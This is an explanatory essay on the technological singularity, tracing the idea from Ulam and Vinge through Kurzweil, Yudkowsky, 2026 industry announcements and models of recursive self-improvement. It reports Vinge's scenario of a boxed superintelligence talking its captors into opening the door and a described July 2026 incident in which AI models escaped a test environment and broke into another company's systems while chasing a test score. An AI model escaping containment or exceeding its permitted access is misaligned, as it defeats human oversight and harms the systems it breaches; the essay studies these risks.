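# Would a technological singularity end human life as it is known? The arguments and the predicted outcomes

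## What a technological singularity is, and what its arrival would end

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines of more than human intelligence drive change faster than people can follow or control. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Some writers mean a moment and others a stretch of years. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) allows for both by referring to "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization.

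Many of these writers add that human life as people know it would then end suddenly. That claim is hard to judge without first saying what it means. Everyone might die. People might live on while machines make the decisions, or they might turn themselves into something their grandparents would not recognise as human. Or work, wealth and old age might just become very different.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity is no longer finite or well defined. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report, Eden (2016) argues that the technological term owes more to black holes. Light cannot escape from inside a black hole's boundary, called the event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. The comparison is with a future that people today cannot foresee.

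### The remark of 1958

The best-known early use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who planned some of the first electronic computers and died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and altering "the mode of human life". This seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

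In Ulam's passage, human affairs "as we know them" come to an end, which leaves room for human affairs of another kind. The passage mentions neither human deaths nor thinking machines. The sentence just before it supports this reading, since it describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and that "entirely different things" would occupy the human mind. Von Neumann also expected a calamity soon after the Second World War, but Ulam reports that fear separately, a page later, and adds that it proved wrong.

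The remark is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. It is a paraphrase of one undated conversation, and Ulam does not make clear which of the two men supplied the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) sent a draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and described it as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book, nevertheless prints the words as a quotation from von Neumann. It also cuts the phrase about the mode of human life, which shows most plainly what was supposed to be changing.

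Eden finds three features in every careful account of a singularity arriving by the middle of this century: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual activity. He traces the term back to von Neumann, but Ulam's report of von Neumann's views includes only acceleration and discontinuity. Vinge noticed that superintelligence was missing and wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

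### Three meanings that conflict, and some others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted the later uses of the word "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school makes a modest core claim and adds a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change the next decades will bring. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

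The event horizon school, which Vinge advocates, argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from anything before it once something smarter takes over. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all. On this view, a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to predict its moves, and would likewise have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to predict what it would do.

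Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky holds this view too. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

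The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky shows this with a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099. Suppose that machines smarter than people arrive well before then. If the strong horizon claim is right, the forecast is worthless, because it requires guessing what a superhuman mind will do. If the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast is far too low, because engineers who think at the speed of transistors will improve chips faster than human engineers did. So a reader cannot consistently combine Kurzweil's date, Vinge's unknowability and Good's speed, although popular accounts do roughly that. Yudkowsky also complains about a fourth, degenerate meaning, in which the singularity is just some huge, unspecified thing that enthusiasts say is coming.

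None of the three claims establishes what would happen to people. In a reply relayed by the economist Hanson (1998) in *Singularity*, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some years more, and the progress that follows would be harder to understand than any in the past. He wrote that the form of the world after that was "not at all specified". Concluding from any of the three claims that human life would end requires further premises about what the machines would do and whether anyone could stop them.

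*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term in the literature. Sandberg agrees that Yudkowsky's three schools are the major groupings, but a singularity in several of the other senses would end quite different things. One of these senses is a phase transition to a new form of organisation. Some theorists expect people to join into a kind of super-organism, as single cells once joined into bodies and came to depend on the whole. Every individual could survive that change but lose their independence.

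Another is the complexity disaster, which does not require a superhuman machine. Sandberg's example is a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues. In it, wealth and innovation rise faster than a city's population, so growth speeds up until it outruns resources, and the city must then innovate or collapse. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the last, so the city eventually needs innovations at a pace that nobody could sustain.

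For a third group the singularity is the inflexion point, the moment of fastest change, after which progress slows. Yudkowsky rejected this as a definition that contains no argument. Others have tried to fit it to data. One study that Sandberg cites, by the physicist D. J. LePoire, put the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925, which would mean that a singularity in this sense has already passed without ending human affairs.

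### How growth can run

Much of the disagreement depends on the shapes of three curves. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each equal step of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. It never reaches infinity, but its growth surprises people. Kurzweil tells of a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner thinks it safe to go on holiday while the pads cover less than one percent of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish.

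In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. Walsh (2016), an Australian computer scientist, gives the example 1/(1 − *t*) in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Its value doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, as in an exponential series, but at times 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before *t* = 1, where the formula reaches infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Walsh points out that many proponents of the technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no such point.

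One equation in Sandberg covers both exponential and explosive growth. Let the speed at which knowledge *X* grows be *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, growth is explosive. For example, when φ is 1.1, *g* is 1 and *X* starts at 1, *X* reaches infinity after ten units of time. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg compares it with the infinities in the theory of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. He thinks a singularity in a growth model probably means that something the model leaves out will take over near that date.

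S-shaped, or logistic, growth starts like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, a typical run is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, 95. The first three or four numbers are almost the same as in the doubling series, so someone with only the early data cannot tell which curve they are on. The ceiling may come from limited resources or from a finite stock of useful facts to discover. Walsh notes that if each generation of machines gains half as much as the last, improvement continues forever but the total never exceeds double its starting value: 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on.

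### Four things that could end

The end of human life as it is known may mean extinction, loss of human control, a change in human nature or a change in the conditions of life. Extinction here means that all humans die and leave no successors that count as human. If humans lose control, they survive but no longer decide the course of events. A change in human nature alters people's bodies or minds so much that it is disputed whether they are still human. A change in the conditions of life leaves people as they are but makes their work, wealth, health or lifespan unlike any before.

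These do not always go together, as two hypothetical cases and one real one show. In the first, a benevolent machine government runs public affairs and leaves daily life alone. In the second, everyone has gone through uploading, the copying of a human mind from a brain into a computer that runs it, and no biological people remain. The real case is the move from foraging to farming.

| Case | Extinction | Loss of control | Change of human nature | Change in the conditions of life |
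|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent machine government | No | Yes | No | No |
| A population of uploaded minds | Disputed | Depends on who runs the computers | Yes | No unaltered people are left |
| Foraging to farming | No | No | No | Yes, over millennia |

Under the machine government nobody's job or marriage changes. Whether anything important has ended depends on what a person values. Someone who judges a society by how well its members live will find no loss, but someone who values self-government will say that the main thing has gone. Most people in history did not choose their rulers either, but that person will answer that those rulers were human and other humans could overthrow them. The loss might not be visible. Vinge, describing the best outcome he could hope for, suggested that unaltered people might still appear to be masters. Ulam's wording is hardest to apply in this case,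 because "human affairs" have stopped if that means politics and war, while the "mode of human life" has not changed.

The uploaded population is also a difficult case because two people could agree on every physical fact about it and still disagree on whether humanity had died out. If the copies count as human, the species has survived in a different material. Otherwise it is extinct, and the copies are only a record of it. Kurzweil forecasts a broader merger with technology and thinks humanity would survive it. He expects a world "that is still human" in which no distinction remains between human and machine, and he identifies humanity with the urge to go beyond present limits. That makes survival easy to secure, perhaps too easy, because a machine with no human ancestor could have the same urge. Uploading also doesn't guarantee a comfortable life. In the economic models by Hanson that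 Sandberg reviews, copying minds is so cheap that their number explodes until the cost of hardware stops it, and the wage of each one falls.

Farming replaced foraging, which had been the human way of life for most of the history of the species, and nearly everyone now alive descends from people who made the change. The first farmers were still human, and nothing else had taken control from them. If a change of this size counts as the end of human life as it is known, then humanity has already lived through one, and the prediction that a singularity will bring another is bold but has a precedent. Human extinction and rule by machines have no precedent, so anyone who predicts them needs a different argument.

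### Two senses of "sudden"

A change can be sudden because it happens fast, within hours or a few years, or because it departs from the earlier trend. An abrupt break is a change that is sudden in either or both of these senses, and it helps to know which one each writer means.

Farming broke the earlier trend in economic growth, but the change was slow. Hanson modelled estimates of world output over two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, and Sandberg reports their doubling times: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. On those figures, farming made the economy grow almost 250 times faster than before. The shift took a few thousand years, which was short compared with the earlier doubling time but much longer than a human lifetime.

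Change can also be fast without departing from its trend. An economy that doubled every 6.3 years would grow about a thousandfold in 63 years, which would transform everything within one lifetime. At the growth rate of the farming era, an economy would grow by about five percent over the same period. Kurzweil's singularity is mostly of the fast and steady kind. He says that growth rates will stay finite and will only appear to "rupture the fabric of human history" to people who have not enhanced themselves. The strong version of the intelligence explosion would be both fast and a break from the trend. Eden finds accounts in which the discontinuity takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades.

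Whether a change departs from the trend also depends on how it is measured. Walsh makes this point about intelligence, which has no agreed unit, by noting that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Steady progress in machines can still be an abrupt change for people. Sandberg describes a model of this, which he credits to Yudkowsky, in which machine ability rises by one point a year on a scale where all humans fall between 100 and 105. Starting from zero, machines would remain below every human for a century and then overtake them all over the next five years, without any acceleration.

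## How far singularity writers agree on a sudden end

Writers who expect a singularity disagree about whether it would quickly end human life as we know it. Vinge wrote the sentence that comes closest to predicting such an end, and people still quote his essay when they announce that the singularity has arrived. But he did not predict that humanity would die out, and several of the best-known later writers reject his timetable.

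### Vinge's essay of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. That question and his subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, make sense only if humans can live on after the human era ends.

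Vernor Vinge saw four routes to an intelligence greater than human. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Only the first route is AI in the usual sense. In the last two, the superhuman intelligences would be altered humans, so the human era could end without machines taking over.

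Vinge based his prediction of such a large change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can test actions in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such tests much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

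His statements about speed vary widely. He says the change might throw out all the previous rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and he mentions a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. In the same passage he makes the far weaker claim that developments once expected in a million years will probably come within the next century. Later he imagines researchers who were only adjusting some parameters finding that their machine has woken up, and he asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He admits that he can offer only analogies, chooses the rise of humankind, and concludes that people will then be in the post-human era. The analogy conveys how large a change he had in mind, but it doesn't support a timetable of days, since humans took many thousands of generations to dominate the other animals.

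Vinge expected the last step to be sudden, but only after a long approach with warning signs. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months.

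Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress.

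Vinge thought, however, that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one lets someone else get it first. He thought locking the machine up would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute of the captors' time, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, but thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its rivals, which competition would then favour.

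Vinge wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," but he thought other outcomes might be more frightening. Superhuman minds might want to use minds of about human ability as components of larger systems, much as people use animals. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but be so devoted to their task that a person like them in Vinge's time would have been put in a mental hospital. None of them would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the nearest thing to a human in the new world.

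Even in Vinge's best outcome, humans would become their own successors. Those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, and a life might last as long as the universe. But a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. Vinge hoped that enhancing human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but admitted he could not show it. Enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly.

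Vinge forecast an end in one of the four senses, a loss of control, for people who remain unaltered. For the others, his best hope was a change in human nature. He considered extinction possible but did not estimate its probability.

### Extinction in Vinge's other work

Seven years before the essay, Vinge published *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a novel in which a few people come out of devices that had held them outside time and find everyone else gone from Earth. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, describes how they reconstruct the last years before the disappearance. Innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stops. The characters have rival theories about what happened but cannot prove any of them.

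Part of this was Vinge's own forecast. In an afterword, he told readers that he expected a singularity in their lifetimes. A columnist for the science fiction magazine Reactor (2008) remembers reaching that page in 1987 and being astonished that he meant it, because the idea had seemed good for a story or two but too silly to believe. The empty Earth, however, was a plot device. Vinge wrote in the afterword that a "clean vanishing of the human race" seemed very unlikely, though he added in brackets that it would fit with astronomers having found no trace of other civilisations, which might have vanished the same way.

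He explained the phrase "the end of the human era" in *Singular Visionary*, an interview in Wired. He said there were many apocalyptic visions and that his own was "very narrow". He expected machines as smart as humans to lead soon to machines smarter than any human, and said the closest analogy was the rise of humans among the animals. Humans drove some animals to extinction, bred others in huge numbers and ignored most of the rest. The analogy therefore implies that machines would be in charge, but not whether humans would survive.

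By 2007 Vinge had come to see the singularity as one of the better prospects. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, in contrast to disasters such as nuclear war. He spent most of the talk on futures without a singularity and asked what chance they offered of "a long human era". In this sense of the term, even a singularity that harmed nobody would end the human era, while stalled technology could prolong it. According to a summary published by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, Vinge still expected AIs to surpass human ability with "shocking suddenness". He doubted that they would exterminate humanity, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup.

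His view of the speed hardly changed over two decades. His estimate of the danger shifted in tone from one text to the next, but he did not say in any of them that he expected extinction.

### Days, decades or doubling times

In a 1965 forecast that Vinge quotes at length, Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. His imagery suggests a sudden change, but he did not say how long it would take. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences.

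Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion that is sudden in both senses, and he has come to argue that a superintelligent machine built with present methods would kill everybody. Of the writers compared here, he best fits the popular picture of a sudden end.

Kurzweil expects changes at least as large, but without a sudden jump. He predicts human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and the merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. The change over those roughly sixteen years would seem sudden only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

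Hanson's position fits neither camp. He thinks the world economy's doubling time could fall to months or even weeks, a far more abrupt change than Kurzweil projects. But he models the result with ordinary economics, so he denies that it is unknowable. If he is right, the change could be sudden for those who live through it even though an economist could have described it in advance.

Brand suggested that a singularity could stretch society as a black hole's gravity stretches a falling traveller, with some people moving far ahead on each new wave of technology while others lagged behind. Different groups would then reach the end of the life they knew at different times, and some might not reach it at all. Brand called the singularity a frightening prospect, but he assumed that people would somehow avoid it and thought that early warnings would help.

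### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity was no longer a forecast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had said something similar a year earlier. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but it describes an arrival that most people would hardly notice. He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, he writes, but the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. People will come to see new wonders as routine, and then expect them. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he writes, on one smooth curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back.

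In this account, the conditions of life change on a large scale. Altman says the 2030s will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before", and he expects some people to "plug in" to machines while many go on living much as they do now. The essay is less consistent about speed. Altman calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and considers what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Progress that much faster might well depart from the smooth curve on which he bases his reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, objected to the essay's tone in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when he thought that by default it would not.

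Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reproduces a post of 22 July in which Musk repeated the claim. Three days after that post, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He still described the change as a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, so his remark fits his 2025 essay better than the headlines suggested. Neither man offered a way to test whether the singularity has begun.

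Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, announced in an August letter to investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that the company had operated on that basis since (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and they had business figures in mind. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 percent in a year, and the number of companies formed through one of its products more than doubled. The median new customer of 2026 was also earning 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. One firm's customers are a narrow sample, but census data partly support this growth. An analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute finds 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat.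 These figures show a boom in small business and a change in how some people work.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the fullest definition in a lecture to an International Monetary Fund meeting in October, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defines the singularity as a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun, and that it was still in its early stages. As evidence, he cited AI systems that had contributed core insights to long-standing mathematical problems, helped to design viruses and drug candidates, and started to operate laboratory equipment. Clark expects better health and more time with loved ones, along with "great wealth and potentially great peril".

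Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in May, when he put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he regarded the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal for the event, with the main change still to come. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had claimed in March that human-level AI was in effect already here. But human-level AI need not set off a singularity, and Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports.

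### The replies

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argued that none of the possible definitions of the singularity had been met. He wrote that people have not merged with machines, can still see ahead, and can still switch AI off. He also argued that AI had not met Good's definition, a machine that surpasses every human. He had once listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, and in July 2026 he judged that current systems could do at most two. He doubted that there would ever be a "single magic moment", and thought that if one came, it would not be this decade. He considered Hassabis's claim about the foothills safer.

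Marcus's point about the off switch is weaker than it looks, because no company or country is prepared to go first, even though humanity as a whole may be able to switch the machines off. Marcus himself says that greed is the main reason nobody uses the switch. In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, when he wrote that competition would defeat any ban.

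Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that he did not believe AI had crossed the threshold and that he thought Altman didn't believe it either. He cited Altman's recent forecast that AI would do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong reply if the singularity means machines that improve themselves without people. It is weaker against Clark, whose definition requires only that science speeds up.

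The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less certain that anyone could tell whether the point of no return had passed. He pointed out that a person who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing anything, although there is no way back. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but they cannot go on learning as people do. He compared each system to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day at work. The black hole analogy lends some support to Altman, because a point of no return need not feel like a break. If Bostrom is right, any announced date, including the Collisons' first of January, is also hard to check.

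One of the experts Business Insider consulted, James Barrat, who has written warnings about advanced AI, did agree with Altman. He pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought this showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought the incident showed something more limited, because the models were still pursuing the test score that people had set as their goal.

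### A change in the idea or in the word

The announcements of 2026 are premature by Vinge's definition. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Some of the year's evidence fits that description. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn says mathematicians may need months or even years to understand them. If the proofs hold up, the model is arguably superhuman in parts of mathematics, but nothing has followed that compares to the days after the awakening Vinge described. People still set the research priorities, and Stripe still counts human customers. Much of what the speakers describe, including the automation of skilled work, matches the symptoms Vinge expected to see before the singularity.

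Altman has changed more than the vocabulary, because he explicitly gives up the idea of a sudden end. He borrows the term "event horizon", which stood for the limit of what anyone can foresee, and then forecasts life beyond it, including details such as robots and lakes. Clark and Hassabis have not given up the sudden end. Clark quotes Vinge on faster progress and on a "new reality", calls the present an early stage and leaves room for peril, which is compatible with a drastic end later on. Hassabis keeps the older meaning of the singularity and denies that it has arrived. Musk and the Collisons said too little to show whether they have given up the sudden end. All of these speakers except Hassabis have made it easier to say that the singularity is here, but as a result the statement implies much less about how human life will go.

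| Writer | What ends or changes | How fast | Sense of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Human affairs "as we know them" | Accelerating, no duration given | Probably the conditions of life |
| Good | The human lead in intelligence | An "explosion", no duration given | Loss of control, unless the machine is docile |
| Vinge | The era in which humans lead | Perhaps days or months, after a long approach | Loss of control; human nature at best; extinction possible |
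| Yudkowsky | Human lives | Sudden in both senses | Extinction |
| Kurzweil | The line between human and machine | Years to decades, on trend | Change of human nature |
| Hanson | The present economy | Doublings in months or weeks | Conditions of life; human nature for uploaded minds |
| Altman | Many jobs, and scarcity | Bit by bit over decades | Conditions of life |
| Clark | The present pace of science | The coming years | Conditions of life so far |

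Of the eight in the table, only Yudkowsky expects extinction, and only he and Vinge clearly describe a break that could be over within months. Kurzweil and Altman deny that there will be a break. All eight expect a change at least on the scale of the industrial revolution, and all but von Neumann attribute it to machines or enhanced minds that match or exceed human ability.

Even that agreement is weaker evidence than the number of writers who share it suggests. "Singularity" means an enormous change, so anyone who expects a modest one has no reason to write about it except as a critic. Marcus and the columnist in Reactor know the same arguments and were not convinced.

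## The argument that machines would improve themselves at a runaway pace

Vinge and Yudkowsky think the break could be over within months because they expect machines to design better machines, faster each time. Good (1965) gave the argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any that people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

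Good wanted this to happen. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work, because machines would design them.

Most of this reasoning is hard to fault, but it doesn't justify Good's certainty that an explosion would follow. A machine that can design a better one might manage only a slight improvement, or need ten years for it, and its successor might need twenty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at universities and at METR, which tests AI systems, use Good's sentence to illustrate the common mistake of assuming that progress must accelerate once machines can do all the research.

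### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic has to say which step fails. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

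1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true. If machines proved unable to design better machines, for example, the argument would be wrong.

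Chalmers's time limits are very loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. If people built a human-level machine in 2250, a better one in 2300 and a superintelligent one in 2350, every premise would be true, even if nobody had lived through a sudden change. Chalmers set these limits to be more conservative than earlier forecasters. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, a date he later dropped. Chalmers thought it would also be reasonable to read "soon after" as "within years", because the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain. But his argument doesn't depend on that reading, so it supports the arrival of superintelligence much better than it supports an abrupt break.

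Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone and leaves aside whether such a machine would be conscious, because a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world either way.

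The second premise holds only if people build the first human-level machine by a method they can improve. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it would not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar defect, since making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

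For the third premise, Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ exceeds its designers by some margin and that each later machine exceeds its own designer by at least the same margin. With a margin of ten percent, 49 steps would multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. The argument works only if more intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the first gain is ten percent and each later percentage gain is only half the last, intelligence levels off, much as in Walsh's example, at about 21 percent above its starting point.

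Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability among people have large effects. Alan Turing could design a computer, he observes, while an average person would design nothing of importance. The example is evidence that a little more ability can matter greatly for one invention, but it is weaker evidence about how hard the next invention will be.

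Some critics deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be. He needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. That link is uncertain, because a machine could become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming any better at making peace.

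### Speed without greater intelligence

Machines might also get faster without getting cleverer. Chalmers credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with setting out this version of the argument in 1985. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines of human ability then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years, but their successors think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If the pattern continues, all the doublings fit into four years.

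The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the last, the extra work cancels out the gain in speed, and progress continues at a steady two years per doubling.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way of weighing these effects. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the capability of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Capability then improves at the speed

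d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra effort yields, since doubling the effort multiplies the speed by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of capability divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. In the simplest version, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same machines, so *R* grows in step with *A*. The equation becomes

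d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1+λ−β)

This is Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress runs away only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which must exceed 1. In steady growth, each doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of capability.

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. In the following examples β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

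| λ | *r* | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | No limit |

Ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, take just under three years in the top row and about ten years in the bottom row. Growth in the top row is hyperbolic, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months.

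Physical limits would stop the top case before it reached infinity. Chalmers notes that a finite energy supply alone would ensure this. Whether the people living through it would notice depends on how high the limit is. If software can improve a millionfold, the top case reaches that limit after about 43 months, and stopping short of infinity makes little difference to anyone. If software can improve only tenfold, the top case takes 17 months and the bottom case 24, so it hardly matters whether *r* is above or below 1.

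The ratio *r* also does not determine how abruptly progress would speed up, only whether it would. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives the same *r* of 1.2, but all the doublings together then take about 90 months instead of 46.

### Estimates of r

In AI research, estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They put a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges were wide and included values below it. They also considered the data poor, because nobody has good measures of how much research went into the software or how much it improved.

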